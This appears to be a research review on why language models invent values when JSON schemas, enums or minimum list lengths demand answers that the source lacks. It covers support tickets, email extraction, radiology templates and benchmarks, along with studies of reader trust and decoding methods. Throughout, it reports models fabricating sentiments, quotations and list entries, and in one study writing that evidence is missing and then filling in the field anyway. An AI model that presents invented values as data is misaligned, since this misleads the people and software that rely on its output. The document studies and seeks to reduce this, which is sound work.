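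The test's design also partly explains the scores of 100%. The strictest schema required a sentiment, and the scoring program counted any sentiment as a fabrication, so a model could avoid a fabrication only by breaking the format. The score therefore measures whether a model breaks the format as much as whether it tends to invent. The schema with escape values tests honesty better because it allowed an answer that was both honest and valid.

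### Whether models use an escape value

GPT-5.5 used the escape values every time and Opus nearly always did. Sonnet and Haiku fabricated about as often when escape values were available as they did in prose. Gemma 4 26B, one of the nine open models, fabricated in 60% of answers when it had the option, compared with 88% in prose, so Usman overstates the result by writing that all nine ignored it. For most models, an escape value seems to help only if the model would have declined to answer when writing prose.

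Usman had put these schemas in the prompt without enforcing them, so Haiku could refuse. In a further test, constrained decoding forced five open models to follow the schema. They fabricated in 98% to 100% of their answers when the schema had no escape values, as the constraint nearly guaranteed, and in every answer when it had them. In 200 trials with escape values, no model used one for the sentiment, the themes or the reaction. (Usman gives the total as 203, but the figures for the five models add up to 200.) The models used an escape value 12 times for the level of controversy, typically after calling the sentiment "positive", listing three themes and quoting an invented reaction.

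Usman takes this pattern as a sign that the models notice the option and decline to use it when that would mean not giving an answer. A simpler explanation is that they were unlikely to report missing replies in any format. All five had fabricated in at least 82% of prose answers and at least 98% of answers to the unenforced schema with escape values. Because of hardware limits, the test also left out Gemma 4 26B, the one open model that had often used the escape values.

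Other experiments show that small open models can use an escape value even under enforcement. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three of them questions with five passages from Wikipedia. The enforced schema began with a decision field that allowed "answer" or "abstain", followed by the answer, a confidence score and the reasoning. In one condition, none of the passages contained the answer. When the prompt told the models to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, each model answered at most 1% of the time.

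Two of those models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were also among the five that never used an escape value for the sentiment in Usman's test. Even without the rule, they answered less than 4% of Setiawan's questions when the evidence was missing. The separate decision field may have helped, because the model has to record whether there is enough evidence before it fills in any content. The tasks also differ. A passage that doesn't name a singer contains little that a model could use as an answer, while a post and thousands of likes may look like evidence of what people think. No experiment has separated these explanations.

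*Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) reports a result between these extremes. Eight open models extracted lists from documents that contained fewer items than the enforced schema required. Allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced the share of lists with too many entries other than "N/A" from 90.1% to 51.0%.

### Enums and text fields

Usman's other setting was customer support. The four commercial models received 20 tickets with details such as priority, call length and number of earlier contacts. Each ticket had the note "call audio not transcribed" in place of the customer's words. The strictest schema required the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a representative quotation.

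GPT-5.5 again fabricated in none of its prose answers, none of its answers with escape values and all of its answers with required fields. But it treated the three fields very differently:

| Field | Type | Invented values in 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Enum | 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 |
| Representative quotation | Text | 0 |

A text field accepts any words, so GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available" in it. The enum accepted only the sentiments on its list, and none meant "unknown". For a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts, GPT-5.5 reported that the customer was "frustrated", which is a reasonable guess, but the ticket doesn't support it. Entries in a list with a minimum length are also ordinary text, so they can hold a disclaimer, although Usman argues otherwise, and GPT-5.5 invented complaints in only three answers. The results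 also contradict the claim in Usman's abstract that GPT-5.5 quotes customers "it never heard".

A short list of answers may also encourage guessing. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models that process images and video, offers this as a hypothesis because guessing from a few options seems to carry little penalty. A random guess among three sentiments would be right a third of the time, whereas an invented quotation would almost never match what the customer said. The guess about sentiment would therefore score far higher on average under the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

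Disclaimers in text fields can cause problems too. A program that copies the quotation into a report would print "no quote available" as though a customer had said it. Null is safer because code can check for it.

### An explicit sign that evidence is missing

None of the three Claude models fabricated anything about the untranscribed calls in any format, including Sonnet, which had invented reactions to 90% of the posts when the schema required them. All four commercial models filled in every field correctly when the tickets included a transcript, so the refusals did not come from general caution.

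Usman suggests that safety training discourages models from attributing invented statements to a particular person more than from summarising the mood of a crowd. But the tickets also stated that the transcript was missing, while the posts gave a reply count and didn't indicate that the text of the replies was unavailable.

Research on models that use software tools supports this second explanation. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), whether models invented a value depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled a failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports fabrication in 35.2% of cases when a tool returned partial data, compared with 16.0% when it denied the request. Like and reply counts are partial data of the same kind. Usman's two settings differ in several ways, so both explanations could be right. The note about the transcript was not enough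 for GPT-5.5, because the required enum gave the model no valid way to act on it.

### Instructions that conflict with the schema

Developers often try to prevent fabrication with an instruction in the prompt. Usman tested one that forbade the model to infer sentiment and told it to say when there was no data about reactions. In an earlier version of the task, this reduced fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models tested (GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models). Phi-4 went from fabricating every time to returning null in every field, and Opus rarely fabricated even without the instruction.

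Each model had only ten trials, so the result rules out a dependable fix but not a modest improvement. If the instruction had lowered a model's true fabrication rate from 100% to 74%, ten fabrications in a row would still occur about 5% of the time.

Usman's conclusion that the schema outranks the instruction is too general, because GPT-5.5 could not follow this instruction without breaking the schema. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) tested conflicts in which a model could follow either the prompt or the schema and still give a valid answer. The models sorted texts using made-up labels, and in some trials the schema's descriptions of the labels contradicted the prompt. These contradictions lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 100% to 73% and Haiku's from 52.5% to 7%. Schema descriptions therefore act as instructions, but GPT-5.5 still usually chose the right label.

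An instruction not to fabricate can work much better when a model may leave a value out. In *PEN-STACK*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked three models for 240 quantities needed to plan changes to a genome, such as the expected number of unintended edits. Only specialised software could calculate these quantities, and a model could avoid an error by not giving a number. With a simple prompt and no access to the software, the models invented between 97.1% and 100% of the quantities. When told not to fabricate values, two models invented none and the third, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, invented five.

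Ali and colleagues still consider instructions too unreliable, because developers would have to test them again on every new model. When the models could use the software to calculate values, none of them invented anything. However, they still had to request the values correctly, and the smallest model obtained only 27% of the required quantities that way, compared with 81% and 84% for the other two.

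### Refusals that break the software

Haiku's refusals kept false reactions out of the data, but a program that expects JSON can't read a paragraph of explanation. It may stop with an error, and the developer may not realise that the model had refused for a good reason. For the posts, only GPT-5.5 with escape values produced no fabrications and no broken output.

For the untranscribed calls, Opus returned valid JSON with its own fields, which gave a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This still broke the requested schema, but a program could recognise the status and record the reason if its developers had prepared for it. Usman recommends training models to refuse this way when they can't fill in a required field honestly.

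Enforcing the schema would have blocked Haiku's explanation and Opus's status field. Any of the four commercial models whose refusal was blocked would have had to name a sentiment. Usman did not run these models under enforcement, so their low fabrication rates may not hold in software that uses it.

### Training and other explanations

Usman attributes the results to developers training models to follow a schema strictly but treating abstention as a weaker preference, so models usually follow the schema when the two conflict. The differences between the Claude models fit this explanation. When fields were required, Haiku, the smallest, never fabricated, while the larger Sonnet fabricated in 90% of answers and Opus in 13%, so size alone can't explain the pattern. But Usman had no information about how these models were trained and did not test the effect of training.

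The explanation also can't account for the fabrications in prose, where the models had no schema to follow. A general habit of guessing seems more likely for the eleven models that fabricated in most of their prose answers, and the grading that Kalai and colleagues describe would encourage that habit.

The commercial models ran inside their developers' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions to the prompt. Usman assumes these instructions would only weaken the effect of the format, but an instruction to follow formats closely could strengthen it. The study covers just two settings, both in English, with posts and tickets that a program generated from templates. Usman expects similar results for medical records and incident reports but did not test them.

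Barali and Paudel call *PhantomFill* the closest study to their own, although they did not repeat its tests. Usman's claim that no existing benchmark measures honesty under pressure from a format needs qualifying, because *ExtractBench* (2026), which came out five months earlier, already counts a value as a hallucination when the correct entry is null. Usman adds the direct comparison with prose.

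### Redesigning the support form

A better schema for the support tickets would give the model a valid way to report that the customer's words are missing. The table shows one redesign, with invented sentiment values. The new fields come first so that the model fills them in before the sentiment.

| Field | Original schema | Redesigned schema | Output for an untranscribed call |
|---|---|---|---|
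| Evidence | None | Text | "The call was not transcribed." |
| Decision | None | "answer" or "abstain" | "abstain" |
| Customer's sentiment | "positive", "neutral" or "frustrated" | The same three, or "insufficient_evidence" | "insufficient_evidence" |
| Main complaints | List with at least one entry | List that may be empty | [] |
| Representative quotation | Text | Text or null | null |

The prompt would add a rule to abstain if the ticket does not contain the customer's words. The model can write a disclaimer in the evidence field before it reaches an enum, which should make it more likely to choose the escape value. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, requiring a reasoning field before the label raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points where there was room for improvement, but the experiment did not measure fabrication.

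All the fields in the redesigned schema can still be required, because each one permits a truthful value. Another option is to let the model omit some fields. dottxt's *optional fields*, a documentation page from the company that published Kurt's rebuttal, warns that requiring every field forces models to hallucinate missing values. But if every field is optional, the software that receives the output can't rely on any of them being present. The company recommends requiring only the fields an application can't work without. For a support ticket, these might be the ticket number and priority, which code can copy from the record.

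The redesign would probably work for GPT-5.5, which never fabricated when it had an escape value. Opus should also do well, since it fabricated nothing about the calls and only 9% of the time about the posts. Haiku and Sonnet fabricated nothing about the calls even with the original schema, so the main benefit for them would be output that software can read, provided they used the new values. The same changes would be much less reliable for describing reactions to posts, where Haiku and Sonnet often fabricated despite having escape values.

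The evidence on small open models conflicts. Usman's results suggest that they would ignore the new values, while Setiawan's suggest that a decision field and a clear rule could work for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Nobody has tested this schema on small open models, so developers would need to try it on tickets with and without transcripts.

Tests on complete tickets matter because a rule about abstaining can suppress useful answers. In Setiawan's experiment, when the passages contained the answer, the rule reduced the share of questions that models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Just under half of the lost answers had been correct. The rule also gave limited protection against false evidence. When Setiawan replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, the models still answered 41.6% of the questions. A support form with an escape value could fail in the same way if someone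 attached the wrong customer's transcript.

For untranscribed calls, code can look for the note in the ticket and fill in "insufficient_evidence" without running a model. This works only when the record marks the evidence as missing. If a transcript exists but the customer never mentions a complaint, something has to read the text to find that out.

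## Lists and radiology forms filled from real documents

If a support call has no transcript, a model has no information to fill in a form, but most documents contain at least part of what a form asks for. A transcript might contain one complaint when the form requires three. Barali and Paudel tested such cases and found that open models often filled the remaining slots with text from elsewhere in the document.

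In one of their examples, a man called Alan emails a colleague to ask what percentage of their time they expect to spend on certain legal matters. The prompt told the model to list all the requests in the email, and the schema set a minimum of three. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, returned this list:

| Entry | What it is |
|---|---|
| The question about the percentage of time | The only request |
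| A remark that the accounting group knows the answer will be a guess | Background information |
| "Thanks, Alan" | The end of the email |

The list is unfaithful even though all its text comes from the email, because it presents two things as requests that are not requests.

### More places than items

The 558 documents in the study included emails, meeting transcripts, receipts, job advertisements, medical case reports, product reviews, Wikipedia sentences and passages from novels. Each contained zero to six items of the kind requested, according to answer lists based on earlier human annotations. As a check, the two researchers each counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the answer lists. One researcher's counts matched the lists for 35 documents and the other's for 38.

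Eight open models with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters extracted the items. Some prompts didn't specify how many items to list. Others included a schema with a minimum number of items, which was either only shown to the model or also enforced through constrained decoding. A list counted as too long if it had more entries than the document had true items, excluding repeats and placeholders such as "N/A".

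The second column of the table covers documents with fewer items than the 3 or 5 requested. The third column gives the share of true items missing from the lists.

| Condition | Lists longer than the true count | True items left out |
|---|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Maximum shown in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| "Up to" the number, in the prompt | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly" the number, in the prompt | 50.9% | 21.6% |
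| Minimum shown in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% | 8.6% |

Even without a minimum number of items, about a third of the lists were too long, because models often list text that is not one of the requested items. Showing a minimum made about another fifth of the lists too long. Enforcing the minimum had a much larger effect, unsurprisingly, because the software prevents the model from ending the list early. The few enforced lists that were not too long mostly reached the minimum with placeholders or repeated entries.

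To separate the effect of a minimum from ordinary mistakes, Barali and Paudel separately examined the cases where a model had listed the right number of items when the schema gave no number. Adding a minimum made 35.2% of these lists too long, while adding a maximum made only 5.0% too long. A minimum did not lengthen the lists when the documents already contained enough items. The models were therefore responding to the empty places, not simply to a number in the schema.

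Six of the eight models clearly wrote longer lists when they were given a minimum. The two smallest did not, but one of them, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema. The scoring program could not read these answers and counted them as empty lists. Among the other seven models, the share of lists that were too long rose from 35.0% to 59.8%.

Minimums of three or five are rare in practice. Of 9,542 public schemas examined, only 0.3% required two or more entries in a list of text or records, but 7.7% required at least one. Even a minimum of one can cause errors if the document contains no items. For 105 such documents, models listed at least one item 34.9% of the time when given no minimum, 42.3% when shown a minimum of one and 82.4% when that minimum was enforced.

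### Real text of the wrong kind

When the schema showed a minimum, 62.9% of the extra entries were real text of the wrong kind, and 29.5% were invented. Most of the rest were true items that the model had split into two. The program that sorted the entries was less reliable at recognising invented ones, and correcting for its mistakes lowers the invented share to about 23%.

These are some of the extra entries:

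| Items requested | True items | Extra entries |
|---|---|---|
| Products on a receipt | One dessert | "SUB TOTAL", "GRAND TOTAL" |
| Skills in a job advertisement, but not software tools | Experience of a certain kind of software development | "Java", "Python", "React JS", "Redux" |
| People in a Wikipedia sentence | Two writers | The Romanian Writers' Society |
| Drugs given to a patient | Three heart drugs | A contrast agent and a sedative, each marked "if applicable" |

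The model invented only the drugs in the last row. Most of the tasks told it to copy text from the document, so the extra slots were easiest to fill with other phrases from the same document. The posts in *PhantomFill*, by contrast, had no replies to copy.

A common safeguard is to have code check that each entry occurs in the source. In Barali and Paudel's test, only 0.6% of invented entries passed this check. But 67.7% of the entries that were real text of the wrong kind also passed, because the check can confirm that "GRAND TOTAL" is on a receipt but not that it is a product. Of all the extra entries written when a minimum number of entries was shown, 46.6% passed.

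The check rejected some real text of the wrong kind because the models had reworded it. It also rejected about a fifth of the correct entries for the same reason, so a developer who relied on it would lose those entries and still accept many false ones.

Placeholders can fail in the same way, as when GPT-4 put Helmut Kaiser's name where his university belonged.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is not to set a minimum. If a minimum is necessary, a developer can add an instruction such as "If the document contains fewer than 3, list all available ones." This reduced the share of lists that were too long to 31.0%, slightly below the share with no number. However, the models also left out more of the true items, 24.3% compared with 17.0% when no number was given.

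The averages hide large differences between the models:

| Model | Too long, no number | Too long, minimum shown | Too long, minimum and instruction | Items left out, no number | Items left out, minimum and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.4% | 62.5% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.1% | 60.9% | 42.2% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 42.2% | 57.8% | 18.7% | 11.5% | 34.6% |

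The instruction undid nearly all of the harm for Gemma, with no downside. It only partly worked for Qwen, and Olmo left out three times as many true items as before. Four of the larger open models tested through online services, including Kimi K3 and two DeepSeek models, still wrote longer lists with the minimum and the instruction than with no number. A developer would have to test the instruction on the model they use.

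When models had to meet an enforced minimum number of entries but could enter "N/A", 51.0% of the lists were still too long. The two smallest models rarely entered "N/A". Ministral 3 14B entered it often enough that only 24.3% of its lists were too long, but it left out 29.4% of the true items, compared with 6.9% when it had no number to meet.

Asking for "up to" a certain number of entries did not prevent the problem either. It shortened some very long lists but lengthened some short ones, as if the number were a target. But it gave the best balance between avoiding false entries and finding true ones, so it may suit a task where both matter.

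The worst remedy was to send a list shorter than the minimum back to the model with an error message repeating the rule, which many software libraries do automatically. Barali and Paudel did this once for every list that was too short for the schema. For documents with too few items to meet the minimum, Qwen3.5-9B listed more entries than there were true items 10.0% of the time before the error message and 69.0% of the time after it. Kimi K3's share rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. Many of the original lists had been short because the document contained few items, so the error message led the models to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

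Letting a model reason before it answered did not help. With a minimum shown, Qwen3.5-9B wrote lists that were too long 43% to 47% of the time without reasoning and 81% to 83% of the time with it. Gemma's rate rose slightly, from 61.8% to 66.1%. In almost nine out of ten of Qwen's overlong lists, the reasoning contained a phrase noting that the document had too few items. The researchers searched for such phrases automatically and did not read the reasoning, so the exact share is uncertain. In a form with an evidence field, a model can likewise write that the evidence is missing and then fill in the next field anyway, especially if the schema gives it no other valid choice.

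### Are the models just following instructions?

The prompt told the model to list the requests, and the schema required three entries. For Alan's email, no truthful list could satisfy both instructions. A model that returns the required three entries has arguably done what it was told, and Barali and Paudel accept this as part of the explanation.

They had decided before the main experiment that the prompt should take priority over the schema, for three reasons. The prompt concerns the document at hand, whereas developers write a schema once for many documents they have not seen. A short list contains correct data, but a list padded to reach the schema's minimum is wrong even though it passes every format check. And if only reaching the minimum mattered, invented entries would be acceptable.

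The first reason is open to dispute, because developers often reuse prompts for many documents too. The second is stronger, because anyone who acts on the list will treat "Thanks, Alan" as a request. The finding that a minimum makes lists longer holds whichever instruction should take priority, but whether the extra length is an error depends on that choice.

The objection does shift some of the blame from the model to the schema, because seven of the eight models wrote shorter lists once they were told that fewer items were acceptable. The researchers also point out that tests of instruction following give credit for reaching a requested count, such as using a keyword at least three times. Training models to do well on such tests could encourage padding, much as right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing.

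The study included no closed commercial models. These may pad less, as GPT-5.5's answers about the untranscribed calls suggest. The researchers also chose roughly equal numbers of documents with zero, one, two and three items, so the results do not show how often real software would encounter a document with too few.

### Radiology reports in 150 templates

Hospitals face the same problem when they convert old free-text reports into searchable forms. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converted about 2.1 million German reports at a Munich hospital. It uses gpt-oss-120B, an open model with 117 billion parameters, and 150 templates designed by radiologists.

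The model identifies the type of scan, then the body region, and then chooses the template that best suits the diagnosis or clinical question. Constrained decoding limits each choice to a list, which includes options for rejecting the report. The model then fills in the template from the report, also under constrained decoding. If the report has no information for a field, the model writes "not mentioned", so every field has a truthful option.

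Five doctors training in radiology compared 920 of the completed forms with the original reports and corrected them field by field:

| Result | Radiography (plain X-rays) | CT |
|---|---|---|
| Forms checked | 513 | 407 |
| Forms with unsupported content | 5 (1.0%) | 6 (1.5%) |
| Fields left unchanged | 83.7% | 92.0% |
| Forms that needed no correction | 7.6% | 25.6% |

Unsupported content was rare, but most forms needed some correction. A radiologist examined the 50 radiography forms and 50 CT forms that differed most from their corrected versions. The main error was incomplete transcription in 31 radiography forms and 32 CT forms, wrong or misplaced text in 16 and 13, and hallucination in 1 and 3. These were the worst forms, so the figures do not show how common each error was overall.

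Puttkammer and colleagues did not have the same model summarise the same reports in ordinary prose, so the low rates of unsupported content can't be credited to the templates. They cite rates of 1.5% to 62% from other work on medical summaries, but those rates depend heavily on the task and on what counts as a hallucination.

The doctors also corrected only forms for which they considered the template appropriate, so the error rates for completed forms exclude those filled in after the model chose a wrong template. In a separate random sample of 914 reports, the model chose appropriate templates for 82.3% of reports, but for only 54.1% of those that covered several body regions. One common mistake was to use a pelvis template for an X-ray of an arm or leg after surgery.

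Puttkammer and colleagues are only partly right to argue that omissions are easier to deal with than inventions because a missing statement leaves a visible blank. "Not mentioned" looks the same whether the radiologist left something out or the model missed it. If the model copies only half of a finding into a field, the field isn't blank.

They also suggest using a similarity score to find forms that need review, since all 11 forms with unsupported content were in the lowest 30% for their type of scan. But they calculated that score by comparing each form with the doctors' corrected version, which would not exist for a new report. They propose comparing the form with the original report instead, but did not test this.

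A template can also have the right fields and still be filled with unsupported phrases. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, studied models that write structured reports directly from chest X-rays. Some described a finding as "new from prior exam" without having received an earlier scan. The radiologists who wrote the training reports had often compared the X-ray with earlier ones, so the models learned to make such comparisons without the evidence. Networks trained on WikiBio learned to add birth dates in the same way. Giving the models the patient's earlier scans and reports made the error less common.

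### Details without a slot

A model can fill in every field correctly and still lose information if the template has no field for it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTAR*, measured this with reports on brain scans of unborn babies. They compared two templates designed by experts with one that a language model had built from 4,000 reports at a single hospital. They then tested how many of the concepts in other reports had a matching field:

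| Template | Fields | Concepts covered, same hospital | Concepts covered, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Society of Paediatric Radiology | 159 | 45% | 54% |
| Compiled from guidelines and medical dictionaries | 51 | 36% | 37% |
| Built from reports | 88 | 81% | 66% |

The society's template had the most fields but still missed about half of what radiologists had written. The template built from reports did best at the hospital that supplied those reports and less well elsewhere. The figures may favour that template, because the same language model helped build it and checked whether fields matched.

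Many of the concepts missing from the completed forms were probably not essential to the main diagnosis. When a model had to infer the diagnosis from the form alone, it scored 0.88 and 0.86 out of 1 with the experts' templates and 0.95 with the other template at the first hospital. These differences are much smaller than the differences in coverage. The missing concepts could still matter to a researcher who later searches the archive for something else.

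Even when a form has a field for a finding, the field can be too coarse to record the details. *TEMPLAR* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that describes "a 2.1-cm spiculated lesion in the right upper lobe", meaning an abnormal area with spiky edges in the upper part of the right lung. If the form records only that a lesion is "present", the entry is true but omits the size, shape and location.

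Adding more fields does not necessarily solve this. Hu and colleagues applied templates built from one collection of whole-body scan reports to another, and a new way of grouping concepts raised coverage from 55% to about 85%. But when a model rebuilt the reports from the completed forms, they shared fewer words with the originals than before.

A later revision of the templates added instructions to keep details such as size and location, along with other changes. On one collection, the revision raised the word-overlap score of the rebuilt reports from 0.67 to 0.82. This is only modest evidence that the instructions helped, because word overlap is a poor measure of accuracy and the other changes may have contributed to the gain. The result is consistent with the lesion example, where information is missing because of how the model fills the field.

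### Missing, null and invented values

To measure these errors, a test has to distinguish between a blank that should be there and one that should not. *ExtractBench*, released by the company Contextual AI in February 2026, does this by comparing a model's JSON with an answer key that people prepared from the document. A field can have a value, be explicitly null, or be missing from the output altogether. Here is how the scoring would classify some outputs for a field that gives the size of a lump:

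| Answer key | Model's output | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | Field missing | Omission |
| 8 mm | 6 mm | Wrong value |
| null | 8 mm | Hallucination |
| null | null | Correct |

For lists, a language model matches the entries with those in the answer key and identifies the missing and extra ones. For Alan's email, it should find the one true request and two extras. All the true items are there (a recall of 100%), but only a third of the entries are correct (a precision of 33%). This method catches extra entries that a search of the source would miss, but it needs an answer key, and people spent about 68 hours preparing the answers for 35 documents.

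The published results combine the different errors into a single pass rate, so they do not show whether models more often omitted information or invented it. That breakdown would be useful because an omission loses true information, while a hallucination adds false information that other software may then use.

In July 2026, the developers of the extraction service LlamaExtract released another benchmark, *ExtractBench*. It treats a field the model leaves out as null and gives credit when null is correct. This matters because the developers describe inventing values for blank fields as the typical error on dense forms.

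Suppose a form has ten fields and the document contains values for six. A model that fills in those six correctly and leaves the others null scores 10 out of 10. A model that fills in the same six correctly but invents values for the other four scores 6. If the test scored only the six fields with answers, both models would get full marks.

Both benchmarks use answer keys with the same fields as the schema, so neither measures the loss of details that have no field. If a radiology schema records only whether a lesion is present, the answer key also omits its size and shape, and a model that writes "present" gets full marks.

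## Readers' trust in fluent errors and their view of plain text

Researchers can use an answer key to see which values are wrong, but most readers have only the text and what they already know. Radboud University's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes a study by the university's communication scientists in which users rated an eloquent AI system that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

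### How fluency can offset an error

The tie doesn't prove that anyone believed the wrong answers. These invented ratings, out of seven, show two ways it could arise:

| | Fluent, correct | Fluent, wrong | Curt, correct | Curt, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers mark down errors and reward fluency | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Readers respond to neither | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the first row, readers subtract a point for the errors and add one for the fluent language. In the second, neither affects the score. In both cases, a developer who saw only the two middle scores could not tell which chatbot was wrong.

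Another study suggests that style does affect trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes work by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on chatbots that varied in how conversational they were. The more conversational the chatbot, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". People tend to assume that machines lack human intuition and judgement, and conversation weakened that assumption. Sundar points out that a chatbot's answer seems tailored because it responds to the user's exact question. However, a conversational style is not the same as fluency, since a weather report can be fluent without addressing anyone.

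Liao and Sundar also found that verification tools can make users more sceptical, but doubting an answer is easier than finding the error in it. When Torroba Hennigen and colleagues linked the numbers in basketball reports to their sources, people checked the reports faster but were no better at finding the wrong numbers.

Changing a model's style through training can also change its answers. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to sound warmer made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with users' incorrect beliefs. These findings concern warmth, which is different from fluency. With a template, a developer can make the wording friendlier without affecting the values that code inserts.

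### How readers rated template sentences

*An evaluation of template and ML-based generation of user-readable text* (Mahlaza, Keet and colleagues, 2021) found no sign that readers dislike templates, though readers who reward good language might be expected to. It tested two systems, both much simpler than today's language models, that used a database to write short descriptions of people. One used templates that the researchers had extracted by hand from Wikipedia sentences. The other was a neural network that wrote sentences with slots. Code filled the slots in both systems.

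Fifty crowdworkers rated these texts and human-written ones from Wikipedia for quality and naturalness on five-point scales. Quality covered grammar, fluency and adequacy, and naturalness meant whether a native speaker could have written the text. The researchers kept only the ratings of the 29 who passed an attention check. The last column covers 66 people about whom all three kinds of text were available, and a tie counts as a win for each kind that tied.

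| Text | Quality | Naturalness | Times rated highest for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.54 | 3.59 | 18 |
| Neural network | 3.64 | 3.60 | 17 |
| Templates | 3.74 | 3.73 | 34 |

The template texts scored highest on both quality and naturalness, but the paper is inconsistent about whether their lead is statistically significant. Its introduction reports no significant difference between the three kinds of text, while its results section reports that the templates scored significantly higher than the human texts on quality and than both other kinds on naturalness. Mahlaza and colleagues advise caution about those tests because the ratings did not follow the distribution that the tests assume. In an earlier trial at the University of Cape Town, 91 people also found the template texts clearer, more fluent and more natural than the network's.

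The human texts may have scored lowest partly because of how they were collected. Some contained names in lower case, stray spaces or part of an image's file name.

### Errors that did not lower the ratings

Puzikov and Gurevych suggested that omissions, hallucinations and bad grammar explained why people rated some neural systems poorly. Mahlaza and colleagues tested this and found that none of these errors significantly lowered the ratings. Of the network's texts, 47 left out facts, 14 both left out facts and added unsupported ones, and 7 did neither. The ratings of these three groups did not differ significantly.

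With so few texts, however, the test could easily have missed an effect. Even if readers had disliked none of the 7 error-free texts, they would have had to dislike at least 7 of the 14 texts with hallucinations for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test could not measure the effect of omissions in the template texts, because every one of them left something out.

Some of the network's errors would also have been hard to notice without the data:

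| Network's wording | Problem | Clue for a reader without the data |
|---|---|---|
| "Leo McKern's son Abigail McKern" | The data says "child", and Abigail is his daughter | The first name |
| "in a 2-2 win over Manchester City" | A 2–2 result is a draw | The score |
| Ted Kleinhans "was a Major League Baseball pitcher" | The data lists his teams but not his position | None |

The third sentence reads more smoothly than the template's version, which gives his birthplace, teams and place of death in three short statements. A reader has no reason to rate it lower. Mahlaza and colleagues make the same point about users of such a system, who can't see the database behind it.

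Obvious mistakes did not always lead to low ratings. The network described the archaeologist Wilhelm Dörpfeld as "a Germany Architect of Barmen and a member of the." Participants gave this text an average quality rating of 3.8, compared with 3.6 for the template's text, which called him "a Architect from Germany". The grammar checker missed the mistake in "a Architect" and found no errors in any other template text. These ratings suggest that some participants read quickly, were generous, or could work out the intended meaning and were satisfied with that.

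### Faithful replies that copy their source

A reply can be faithful and grammatical but still poor. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, studied chatbots that answer from a supplied passage. In one of their examples, a user mentions that the basketball player Stephen Curry has a brother. The passage describes a scoring record by the brother, Seth, and his move to another team. A chatbot that recites both facts is faithful to the passage but ignores the conversation. A better reply confirms that Stephen has a brother, Seth, who also plays professionally, and then mentions a team.

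They call the missing property expressiveness and divide it into three parts: responding to the conversation, working information into the reply instead of copying it, and varying the language. Each has an automatic measure. Coherence compares the meaning of the reply with that of the conversation, and variety is based on the share of different words and word sequences. The measure of copying is

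> creativity = coverage / √density

Coverage is the share of the reply's words that belong to passages copied from the source. Density also depends on how long those passages are. It is the sum of their squared lengths divided by the length of the reply.

For example, a ten-word reply might copy eight words from the source. If they form one passage, coverage is 0.8, density is 64/10 = 6.4 and creativity is about 0.32. Splitting them into four separate pairs leaves coverage at 0.8, but lowers density to 16/10 = 1.6 and raises creativity to about 0.63. The measure doesn't depend on whether the other two words are true, so Yang and colleagues scored faithfulness separately.

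They compared ways of choosing each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling picks at random from a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling picks from the most probable tokens that together reach a set probability. Context-aware decoding favours tokens that the supplied passage makes more probable. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, now an old model, on conversations with supplied facts. The last column shows the percentage of replies that a judge model classified as faithful.

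| Method | Variety | Coherence | Creativity | Faithful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 31.4 | 57.3 | 30.0 | 86.9% |
| Top-k sampling | 36.2 | 57.2 | 34.5 | 75.3% |
| Nucleus sampling | 35.6 | 57.2 | 34.3 | 79.7% |
| Context-aware | 29.2 | 52.8 | 21.7 | 90.4% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 35.6 | 57.6 | 29.9 | 90.8% |

Sampling made the replies more varied but less faithful. Context-aware decoding did the opposite, and in one example it copied the supplied information without answering the user's question. The methods' ranking is more informative than the percentages, because the paper's method scored only 32.4 out of 100 on another measure of faithfulness.

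The trade-off was smaller in larger models. Switching from greedy decoding to top-k sampling lowered the share of faithful replies by 5.1 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, 2.5 points for one with 7 billion and 0.3 points for one with 14 billion.

### Combining two sets of probabilities

The researchers' own method, collaborative decoding, runs the model on the conversation both with and without the supplied passage. It then combines the scores that each run gives to every possible next token:

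> combined score = α × score with the passage + (1 − α) × score without it

The run with the passage contributes the facts, and the run without it contributes more natural wording. The weight α rises when the model is more confident with the passage than without it, or when the two runs disagree. With the setting that worked best and equal confidence in both runs, α is 0.75 if the runs agree completely and about 0.83 if their divergence, a measure of disagreement, is 0.5.

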